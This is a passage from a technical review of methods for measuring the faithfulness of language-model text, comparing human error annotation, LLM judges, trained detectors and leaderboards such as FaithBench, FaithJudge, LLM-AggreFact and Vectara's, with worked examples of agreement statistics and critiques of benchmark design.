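Agreement on the type of error was also high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79 after the corrections. Most types, such as number errors, are easy to tell from the others. All three annotators agreed on 67% of number errors and 71% of name errors, but only 36% of word errors.

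### What a single score would hide

A yes/no label would have been nearly useless for these reports. With averages of 15 to 21 errors per report, all three systems would probably have scored zero under the one-error rule. The marks show that one system made about a quarter fewer errors than the others but more context errors, 1.6 per report compared with 0.4 and 0.7. (The systems described different games, so this comparison is rough.)

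Marked errors also show what an automatic metric misses. Thomson and Reiter tested an extended version of RG, the fact-extraction metric that Dhingra and colleagues had used on WikiBio. It found 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors but can't detect the other types, so it found only about a quarter of the 418 errors. Researchers had reported RG scores above 90% for systems of this kind. One error RG missed was a claim that the Toronto Raptors outscored the Miami Heat 64–52 in the first half. The data give points per quarter and for the whole game, and RG doesn't add up the quarters.

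Marking errors this well cost about $30 per report in payments and fees, plus half an hour of a researcher's time. Reiter and Thomson (2020) followed up with *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy in Natural Language Generation*, a proposal that invited other researchers to find cheaper methods and test them against error marks of this kind. *Generation Challenges* (2021) describes the resulting collection of 90 reports, all marked by the same three annotators.

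### The same guidelines for people and LLMs

LLMs could be a cheaper way to mark errors. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) compared them with crowd workers on weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that other LLMs had written from data. The researchers gave 230 people a qualifying task and chose the best 50 to annotate 1,200 test texts. Six LLMs from 2024 and early 2025 received the same guidelines as the workers in their prompts.

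The annotators labelled each passage they marked as contradictory, not checkable, misleading, incoherent, repetitive or "other", and explained why. The first two types correspond roughly to contradictions and unsupported additions. Incoherence and repetition are not faithfulness errors, so a marked text may still be faithful. The categories don't cover omissions, since there are no words to mark.

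Kasner and colleagues chose the prompt using a smaller development set, which they apparently annotated themselves. Removing the detailed guidelines lowered Llama 3.3's agreement with these annotations from 0.16 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and raised the number of passages it marked per text from 2.4 to 3.4. Asking Llama to reason step by step also halved its agreement, to 0.08, but in this case because it marked too few passages. It marked only 0.8 per text, because its reasoning often led it not to report an error. Adding five worked examples helped Llama but not DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers.

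### Agreement when the marks differ in number and place

Kappa for whole texts assumes that two raters label the same items. Here the annotators also decide what the items are. Suppose the data for Tuesday give cloud until noon, clear sky afterwards and a high of 23 degrees, and the text reads "Tuesday will be sunny, with a high of 25 degrees." Two annotators mark it as follows:

| Annotator | The weather | The temperature |
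|---|---|---|
| A | "sunny", contradictory (5 characters) | "25", contradictory (2 characters) |
| B | "sunny", misleading (5 characters) | "a high of 25 degrees", contradictory (20 characters) |

Overlap F1 compares the characters that both marked with the total that each marked:

F1 = 2 × (characters marked by both) / (characters marked by A + characters marked by B)

A marked 7 characters and B marked 25, with 7 in common. What Kasner and colleagues call the soft score ignores whether the types match, so F1 is 14/32 ≈ 0.44. The hard score counts only the shared characters given the same type, here the two in "25", so F1 is 4/32 ≈ 0.13. A and B found the same two errors, and neither made a clear mistake.

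Gamma (γ) is more forgiving of differences in length. It pairs up the two annotators' marks in whatever way makes the total cost lowest, then compares that cost with the average for randomly placed marks:

γ = 1 − (observed cost) / (expected cost)

A γ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the usual version, an unpaired mark or a difference in type has a penalty of 1. The penalty for a difference in position is the distance between the starts plus the distance between the ends, divided by the combined length of the marks, then squared. The two marks on "sunny" therefore have a penalty of 1. The temperature marks start 10 characters apart and end 8 apart, and their combined length is 22, so their penalty is (18/22)² ≈ 0.67. The average is 0.83. If the penalty for random marks averaged 1.5, γ would be 1 − 0.83/1.5 ≈ 0.44, well above the hard F1.

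Texts without marks need separate treatment. If neither annotator marks anything, F1 is undefined (0/0), even though they agree completely. If only one marks any errors, F1 is 0, however minor those errors are. Kasner and colleagues therefore also report a score for agreement on texts with no marked errors. A simple score of this kind is the number of texts both annotators left unmarked, divided by the number at least one left unmarked. If A leaves 30 texts unmarked, B leaves 40, and 25 of these are the same texts, the score is 25/45, or 56%. This score is closer to a yes/no label for faithfulness than the overlap scores are, though a text marked only for repetition would count as having an error.

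### Agreement among crowd workers and LLMs

Pairs of crowd workers who annotated the same texts had an average hard F1 of 0.13, a soft F1 of 0.21 and a γ of 0.25. The paper's text has the two F1 figures the wrong way round. Soft F1 ignores error types, so it can't be lower than hard F1.

By either F1 score, all six LLMs agreed with the crowd workers more than the workers agreed with each other, but by γ only o3-mini did. The table gives hard F1 between each LLM and the crowd workers. Its last column comes from a separate check, in which several of the paper's authors judged whether 18 of each model's marks were correct.

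| LLM | Football | Phones | Weather | Marks judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 7 of 18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 5 of 18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 7 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 11 of 18 |
| o3-mini | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 10 of 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 12 of 18 |

Agreement was lowest on phone descriptions for every model, perhaps because phrases such as "long-lasting usage" are a matter of opinion. Claude agreed with the workers more than DeepSeek-R1 did on all three kinds of text, but fewer of its marks were correct. That reversal could be due to chance, since each model had 18 marks, but it is a reason not to treat agreement with crowd workers as a measure of accuracy.

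The models agreed with the researchers' own annotations only slightly more than with the crowd workers'. With the same prompt, Llama's F1 was 0.16 against the researchers on the development set and 0.15 against the crowd workers on the test set. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.23 and 0.19. The two sets contain different texts, so the comparison isn't exact, but careless crowd work seems unlikely to be the only reason for the low scores.

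Another reason is that people and LLMs often disagree about the type of an error. In Kasner and colleagues' table of the types each chose, averaged over the six models, they agreed in 673 of 1,120 cases, or 60%. Because both used "contradictory" about two thirds of the time, chance agreement is 49% and kappa is only 0.21. The distinction between contradictions and unsupported additions was especially unreliable. Of 125 passages that people called not checkable, the LLMs called 52 contradictory and only 32 not checkable. Separate counts of these two kinds of error from annotations like these are therefore much less trustworthy than their combined count.

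### How many of the marks were right

Kasner and colleagues judged 52 of the six models' 108 marks on descriptions of data (48%) to be correct. The three reasoning models (the last three in the table) had 33 of 54 correct, compared with 19 of 54 for the other three. The researchers suggest that reasoning helps because descriptions of data often involve numbers.

In some of the remaining marks, the model found a real problem but gave it the wrong type, for example by calling a contradiction incoherent. In others it was too fussy, for example when it called a rounded value misleading. In the worst cases it misread the data, once claiming that there were no wind speeds when there were. Some explanations were about omissions, which the annotators weren't supposed to mark. GPT-4o sometimes marked a passage and then explained that it matched the data.

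The paper also counts it as a mistake to mark "long-lasting usage" as a factual error, because the phrase is subjective. That is debatable under a strict definition of faithfulness, because if the data give only a battery's capacity, they don't establish that the phone lasts long.

The crowd workers did no better than the LLMs. In a sample of 108 of the workers' marks, the authors judged 45% correct, compared with 48% for the LLMs and 61% for the reasoning models. The gap between the workers and the reasoning models is about 16 points, with a rough 95% interval of 0 to 32, so it may be small. The explanations were slightly better than the marks, at 55% correct.

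These percentages probably understate the share of all marks that were correct. The LLM sample contained three marks of each type from each model, so a sixth of its marks were "contradictory", compared with about two thirds of those in the table of types. If, for example, 80% of the contradictory marks and 42% of the others were correct, the figure for the sample would be 48%, but about 68% of all the marks would be correct. The same applies to the crowd workers if their marks were sampled in the same way.

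Low pay per text may explain some of the workers' mistakes. Annotating 1,000 texts cost about $500, or 50 cents each. At the study's basic rate of £9 an hour, 50 cents pays for about two and a half minutes of work, while Thomson and Reiter allowed 25 minutes per basketball report. The texts in this study may have been shorter, but probably not ten times shorter. Annotating the same 1,000 texts with o3-mini cost $3.60, about 1/140 of what the crowd workers cost.

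### Human agreement as a ceiling

Kasner and colleagues treat agreement between people as a realistic upper limit for an LLM. They conclude that the strongest models have reached human level on descriptions of data, and that the benefits of automating this work already outweigh the problems. But all six models exceeded this supposed limit on F1, including GPT-4o, even though only 5 of the 18 GPT-4o marks that were checked were correct.

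Two annotators can both be mostly right and still agree poorly if each marks only some of the errors. Even the LLM marks that the authors judged correct had only a 51% overlap with the human marks, or 24% if the error types also had to match. Many of these LLM marks were presumably on real errors that the crowd workers had missed.

Suppose a set of texts contains 100 errors, 20 of them obvious. Each of two crowd workers marks all 20 obvious errors, a random 20 of the other 80, and ten passages that have no errors. For each worker, 40 of the 50 marks are correct, or 80%. Both workers mark the 20 obvious errors and, on average, five of the others. If we count marks instead of characters, the F1 between the two workers is 2 × 25 / (50 + 50) = 0.50. If matching marks must also have the same error type, and the workers agree on the type for only 60% of the shared marks, F1 falls to 0.30. Differences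 in the length of the marked passages would lower it further.

The table compares one of these workers with three other annotators, ignoring types.

| Compared with | Marks made | Errors found | F1 with the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other worker | 50 | 40 | 0.50 |
| An annotator who finds every error and nothing else | 100 | 100 | 0.53 |
| An annotator who marks only the obvious errors | 20 | 20 | 0.57 |

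Both added annotators score above human agreement, and the one who misses 80 errors scores highest. An LLM that scores above human agreement could therefore be better than the workers or much less thorough. The check of individual marks in Kasner and colleagues' study is more informative, but it measures only precision, so it can't reveal errors that neither the LLMs nor the people marked.

More annotators would help if they missed different errors. A majority vote works for Thomson and Reiter's careful annotators, who each found most of the errors. It would work badly for the two workers above and a third like them, because at least two of the three would notice only about 16% of the 80 less obvious errors. Keeping every mark any of them made would catch 58% of them, but someone would then have to remove the false alarms, as with the re-checked summary labels.

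Kasner and colleagues recommend testing an LLM on an expert-annotated sample before using it on new data. Thomson and Reiter's screening test could be adapted for this, since it compares each worker's annotations with known errors instead of with other workers' annotations. For an LLM, the test would also need a limit on false alarms, because a model that marked every word would find every error.

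## Summaries by recent models: trained detectors, LLM judges and human labels

Many of the human labels discussed so far are for texts by models that are now old. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) had people label summaries by ten language models in use in 2024, from GPT-4o to the much smaller Mistral-7B. They chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. Most detectors scored close to 50% on this selection, so the result is weaker evidence about detectors in general than it seems.

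### Disputed summaries and four grades

The source passages come from a public leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that employs many of the researchers. Each passage has ten summaries, each by a different model. Bao and colleagues ran five detectors on the summaries: two trained models from Google (True-NLI and TrueTeacher), Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as judges. They kept passages where the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries, then dropped passages with stray captions, advertisements or specialised sports terms. That left 75 passages and 750 summaries.

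Two or three annotators marked and graded the doubtful words in each summary. The examples below are invented and refer to the pneumonia patient's record.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Not in the source, but general knowledge supports it and a reader would accept it | "pneumonia, a lung infection" |
| Questionable | People may disagree on whether it is an error | "a chronic cough" for "persistent cough" |
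| Unwanted | Contradicts the source, or adds something with no support anywhere | "a 21-year-old woman" |

A summary with no marks is "consistent", and any other summary gets the worst grade an annotator gave it. Averaged over the ten models, 57% of the summaries were unwanted, 10% questionable, 10% benign and 23% consistent.

Under the strict definition of faithfulness, benign additions are also errors, and counting them can change a ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third when only summaries graded unwanted counted against a model (48% of its summaries), but came seventh when all three grades counted (83%).

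After a round of discussion, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for the consistent and unwanted grades, 0.68 with benign as a third category, and 0.58 when benign summaries counted as consistent and questionable ones formed the third category. Before the discussion, alpha was as low as 0 in some cases, so the annotators, most of them specialists in this kind of error, often noticed different things when they worked alone.

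### What the selection does to the scores

If five detectors disagree about a summary, at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose each is right about 80% of summaries, independently of the others. Out of 1,000 summaries we would expect:

| How the five verdicts split | Summaries | Share of verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 328 | almost 100% |
| 4–1 | 416 | 79% |
| 3–2 | 256 | 56% |

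Detectors that are right 80% of the time would score only 56% on a benchmark made entirely of 3–2 splits. Even better detectors could not average above 60% on such summaries, because at least two of the five verdicts are always wrong. FaithBench's rule was looser, since it accepted any disagreement and up to three undisputed summaries per passage, but it also lowers scores.

This arithmetic applies only to the five detectors used to select the texts. Other detectors lose accuracy only if the same texts mislead them, and the results suggest that this happens. The table gives balanced accuracy, with benign summaries counted as faithful and questionable ones as unfaithful.

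| Detector | Helped select the summaries? | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Yes | 52.0% |
| TrueTeacher | Yes | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | Yes | 56.2% |
| AlignScore (large) | No | 52.0% |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa version) | No | 52.0% |
| o1-mini, simple prompt | No | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o with RAGAS, which checks claims one by one | Not in this form | 62.3% |

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, ran several detectors on both FaithBench and an older set of summaries. HHEM fell from 76.6% on the older set to 52.6% on FaithBench. MiniCheck-7B, which had no part in selecting FaithBench's summaries, fell by about as much, from 79.9% to 55.7%. The two sets also differ in other ways, so the selection may not explain the whole drop. But a detector's FaithBench score does not estimate its accuracy on ordinary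 summaries, and Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings hold only for these difficult summaries.

They also report that for nine of 13 detectors, more than 70% of the mistakes were unwanted summaries accepted as consistent. This is partly because 57% of the summaries were unwanted, so 57% of the mistakes from labeling by coin flip would also be of this kind. The excess over 57% suggests that most detectors are too lenient with these texts.

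### FaithJudge: nine labelled summaries of the same article

Tamber and colleagues tried to improve LLM judges by showing them human labels. Their method, FaithJudge, assesses one of an article's ten summaries by giving the judge the article and the other nine summaries. For each of the nine, it also provides the words that annotators marked, the related article passages, and the grades. The judge then decides whether the tenth summary is consistent with the article.

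The next table compares this with plain prompting, using the best of three prompts for each model. The test excludes benign and questionable summaries, so it is easier than Bao and colleagues' version.

| Judge | Best plain prompt | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
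| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 68.8% | 84.0% |

The best judge's gain of 15 points is large. With the labelled examples, o3-mini caught 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones.

The examples may help the judge in two ways, though. They may show it how strict the annotators are, which would help with any article, or they may give it answers for this one. Suppose a hospital letter mentions antibiotics, and four of the nine labelled summaries say "amoxicillin", which annotators marked as an error each time. If the tenth summary also says "amoxicillin", the judge can flag it without reading the letter. Ten models summarising the same passage probably make some of the same mistakes, particularly when the passage was chosen because it was tricky.

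Testing the judge with nine labelled summaries of a different article would show how much of the gain comes from learning the standard, but Tamber and colleagues don't report such a test. They do show that the judge catches more errors when given more examples, while its false alarms increase only slightly, but either explanation would produce that result.

The annotators' mistakes can also inflate the score. If they overlooked the same error in several summaries, the judge learns from those examples to accept it, and then agrees with the wrong label on the tenth summary. Tamber and colleagues noticed some wrong labels in FaithBench.

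FaithJudge may still suit its intended purpose, which is to rank new models on a fixed set of articles that people have already annotated. But a developer shouldn't expect 84% on a new document, which has no labelled summaries. The figure may also be too high for new models' summaries of the annotated articles, because those models' errors may not resemble any of the nine examples.

FaithJudge was also more accurate than plain prompting on three kinds of text from RAGTruth, a collection of human-labelled responses by six older models. Its balanced accuracy was about 85% on all three, while plain prompting scored 75% on descriptions of data, 82% on answers to questions and 80% on summaries.

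FaithJudge still missed most summaries with benign additions, flagging only 34 of 84 (40%), compared with 81% of unwanted summaries. Ramprasad and Wallace's test with altered articles did not establish whether LLM raters are more lenient towards true details that the source doesn't mention, but this judge was. It may have relied on its own knowledge or learned from the examples that people consider such additions harmless. Counting both benign and questionable summaries as unfaithful lowers FaithJudge's balanced accuracy to 77.6%, compared with 65.2% for the plain prompt.

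### LLM-AggreFact: two points in two years

LLM-AggreFact combines existing datasets rather than collecting difficult cases as FaithBench does. It grew out of the MiniCheck study and now contains 11 datasets of claims, with each claim paired with a source document and a human yes/no label. Its leaderboard ranks checkers by their average balanced accuracy across the datasets. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, written when Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 were new, reports that MiniCheck-7B beat every larger model on the list. Bespoke Labs, which built MiniCheck-7B, reports a score of 77.4% for it and 71.8% for Vectara's HHEM 2.1.

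*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best published average as of 15 November 2026 was 79.45%, achieved by nimble-v4-max. This 27-billion-parameter model answers closed questions with a probability instead of writing text. The top five models were all of this kind, and one point separated first from fifth.

Two points is very little progress for a period in which language models improved so much. The labels may be part of the explanation. On ExpertQA, one of the datasets, the six leading systems come from several companies, yet all score between 59.0% and 60.6%. Debatable labels seem at least as likely a cause of these similarly low scores as a weakness the systems share.

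Hobbs and Hinson sell a checker that combines three models, and they report a score of 79.51% for it. The 95% interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, so it is level with the leader. About half of its 1.7-point lead over one of its component models comes from one dataset of news summaries with 57 unsupported claims, of which the combined system caught 33 and the component caught 21. An unweighted average gives those 57 claims as much influence as the 1,269 from RAGTruth.

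The three component models, which Hobbs and Hinson don't name, show how much an average can hide. Two are of the same type as nimble-v4-max, and the third is a general-purpose frontier model. On a sample of 2,992 claims they scored:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Reader B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
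| Reader C, the frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| All three combined | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

Readers A and C are a point apart but would make a very different mix of errors in use. If 100 of every 1,000 claims were unsupported, Reader A would miss 32 of them and raise 95 false alarms, while Reader C would miss about 21 and raise 183. Which is better depends on how harmful a missed claim is compared with a false alarm. Each reader was given only one prompt, and another wording might have changed the balance between misses and false alarms.

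The small checkers have thus kept up with large models on this collection, but they may not do so on other texts. The labels are public, so any leaderboard system's training data may have included them, and developers can tailor a checker to these 11 datasets.

### Leaderboards that rank generators

LLM-AggreFact scores checkers against human labels. Other leaderboards use a checker to score the models that write the text, so the checker's mistakes affect the ranking.

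Vectara's leaderboard, which dates from 2023, has each model summarise short passages (median about 217 words) and reports the share of summaries that HHEM classifies as unfaithful. In the table of 22 October 2026 quoted by Hobbs and Hinson, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. Older models often had lower rates. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had 5.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 7.0%, compared with 12.1% for the newer Gemini 4 Argon.

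Hobbs and Hinson take these as the models' actual error rates. That is risky, because HHEM is far from accurate. When Tamber and colleagues checked HHEM-2.1-Open against human labels on four datasets, its balanced accuracy on whole summaries averaged 65.8%. Suppose two models each write 5% unfaithful summaries, and the detector catches 60% of them. If it also raises false alarms on 4% of the first model's faithful summaries and 10% of the second's, it will report

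0.60 × 5% + 0.04 × 95% = 6.8% and 0.60 × 5% + 0.10 × 95% = 12.5%.

That is about the size of the gap between the two Gemini models, and it requires no difference in faithfulness. The second model might only have to paraphrase more to produce this gap, since Godbole and Jia found that metrics are biased against heavily paraphrased text. Newer models may well add more unsupported material too, but we can't tell from these rates.

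Vectara's leaderboard may rank models more reliably than it estimates their hallucination rates. Tamber and colleagues found that it reversed 16 of the 45 pairs among the ten FaithBench models, compared with their order by human labels. FaithJudge reversed six. But the ranks that Bao and colleagues print for the same models imply only five reversals for the leaderboard. The two papers combined the annotators' labels differently and may have used different versions of the leaderboard. With five reversals, HHEM ordered 89% of the pairs correctly, although it was close to guessing on individual disputed summaries.

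FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, 2024) is a leaderboard for answers based on a supplied document. Several LLM judges assess every response, to limit the effect of any judge favouring its own model family. They first disqualify responses that don't adequately address the request, so a model can't score well by saying almost nothing. They then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining responses. The developers used a separate test set to choose the judges' prompts and measure the judges' agreement with human raters.

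At launch, the FACTS judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Tamber and colleagues used one of the FACTS prompts with GPT-4o alone. It averaged 76.6% on four datasets, compared with 65.8% for HHEM, but scored only 65.9% on FaithBench. Adding judges doesn't always help. On FaithBench, a majority vote of four models using the FaithJudge examples scored 80.2%, while o3-mini, one of the four, scored 84.0% alone.

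The choice of judge also affects the reported error rates far more than it affects the ranking. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge one another's responses to the same 511 tasks, all with FaithJudge examples. The table gives the number of responses judged unfaithful.

| Responses by | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
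| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

The error rate for o3-mini ranges from 6% to 18%, depending on the judge. All three judges rank Llama last and disagree only about which model comes first, where the scores are close. No judge clearly favours itself. Gemini's scores perhaps lean slightly towards o3-mini, to Gemini's own disadvantage.

### Clinical-trial summaries

A checker that does reasonably well on public datasets may do badly on specialised text, so some researchers run their own small validation. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, producing 1,800 summaries. A small entailment model estimated the probability that the whole trial record entailed each sentence, and a summary's score was the mean of these probabilities. One annotator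 also rated 51 of the summaries from 1 to 3 on six aspects.

The Spearman correlation between mean entailment and the combined human score was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.53. Williams takes this as support for using the metric as a guide to overall trends. This support is weak because the metric was the best of three tried, and the combined score covers omissions and one-sided reporting as well as faithfulness. For unsupported claims, the aspect closest to faithfulness, the correlation was −0.06. With 51 summaries, the interval is roughly −0.33 to 0.22, so any relationship is too weak to be useful.

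Williams's explanation is that a plausible invention doesn't contradict the record and therefore gets a normal entailment score. But the checker should class such a sentence as "neither" and give it a low probability of entailment. The average scores, between 0.16 and 0.25 for the three models, suggest a simpler problem, which is that the checker found little support for most sentences, true or not. Entailment models do badly with premises like these long records full of results, as the earlier tests on whole news articles showed.

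Another result suggests a problem with the metric. The study's clearest correlation is between the probability of contradiction and the rating for balanced reporting, and it is positive (interval 0.22 to 0.66). Since 3 is the best rating, the annotator tended to give better ratings to summaries that the model scored as more contradictory, unless Williams reversed a sign without saying so.

The study then uses the same metric to test whether adding research abstracts to the prompt makes summaries more faithful. Mean entailment rose by 0.0125 (p < 0.0001). The p-value is small because the test used 1,800 pairs of summaries, and it shows only that the metric's scores rose. Unsupported claims were the most common fault the annotator found, and there is no good evidence that the metric detects them.

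### Meeting summaries

Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026), in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, validated their judge more carefully. They were comparing ways to train a summariser on five collections of meetings. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, splits a summary into single facts and decides whether the transcript supports each one. Two annotators, working independently and without seeing the judge's labels, also checked 213 facts from 30 meetings against the transcripts. The annotation guidelines cover many borderline cases. For example, if someone said "around 25 euros", then "exactly 25 euros" is unsupported, and so is a fact that presents a proposal as a decision.

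| Pair | Kappa | 95% interval | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two annotators | 0.80 | 0.71–0.87 | 91% |
| Judge and first annotator | 0.62 | 0.52–0.72 | 81% |
| Judge and second annotator | 0.57 | 0.47–0.67 | 78% |

Here the human raters agreed with each other clearly more than the model agreed with them, unlike in the study of marked errors by Kasner and colleagues. This task was narrower, since everyone judged the same isolated facts without having to find errors first.

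The two annotators agreed with each other but not with the judge on 34 facts, and 32 of these were facts that the judge accepted and both annotators rejected. The annotators saw long transcripts cut short, and had to reject any fact that might have come after the cutoff. If the judge saw more of the transcript than they did, some of those 32 acceptances were correct.

Sood and colleagues conclude that the judge's faithfulness scores are upper bounds. The true figures could be a good deal lower. The sample contained roughly equal numbers of facts that the judge had accepted and rejected, so around a third of its acceptances were wrong by the annotators' standard. The judge accepts about 79% of this summariser's facts. If a third of those acceptances are wrong, only a little over half of the facts are supported.

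They also argue that this leniency doesn't affect their comparisons between training methods, because the same judge scored every system. If the judge misses the same share of errors in each system's output, the ranking is still correct, though the gaps between systems shrink. But the annotators checked only one system. If another training method produced fewer blatant errors and more subtle ones, the judge would rate it as an improvement when the annotators might not.
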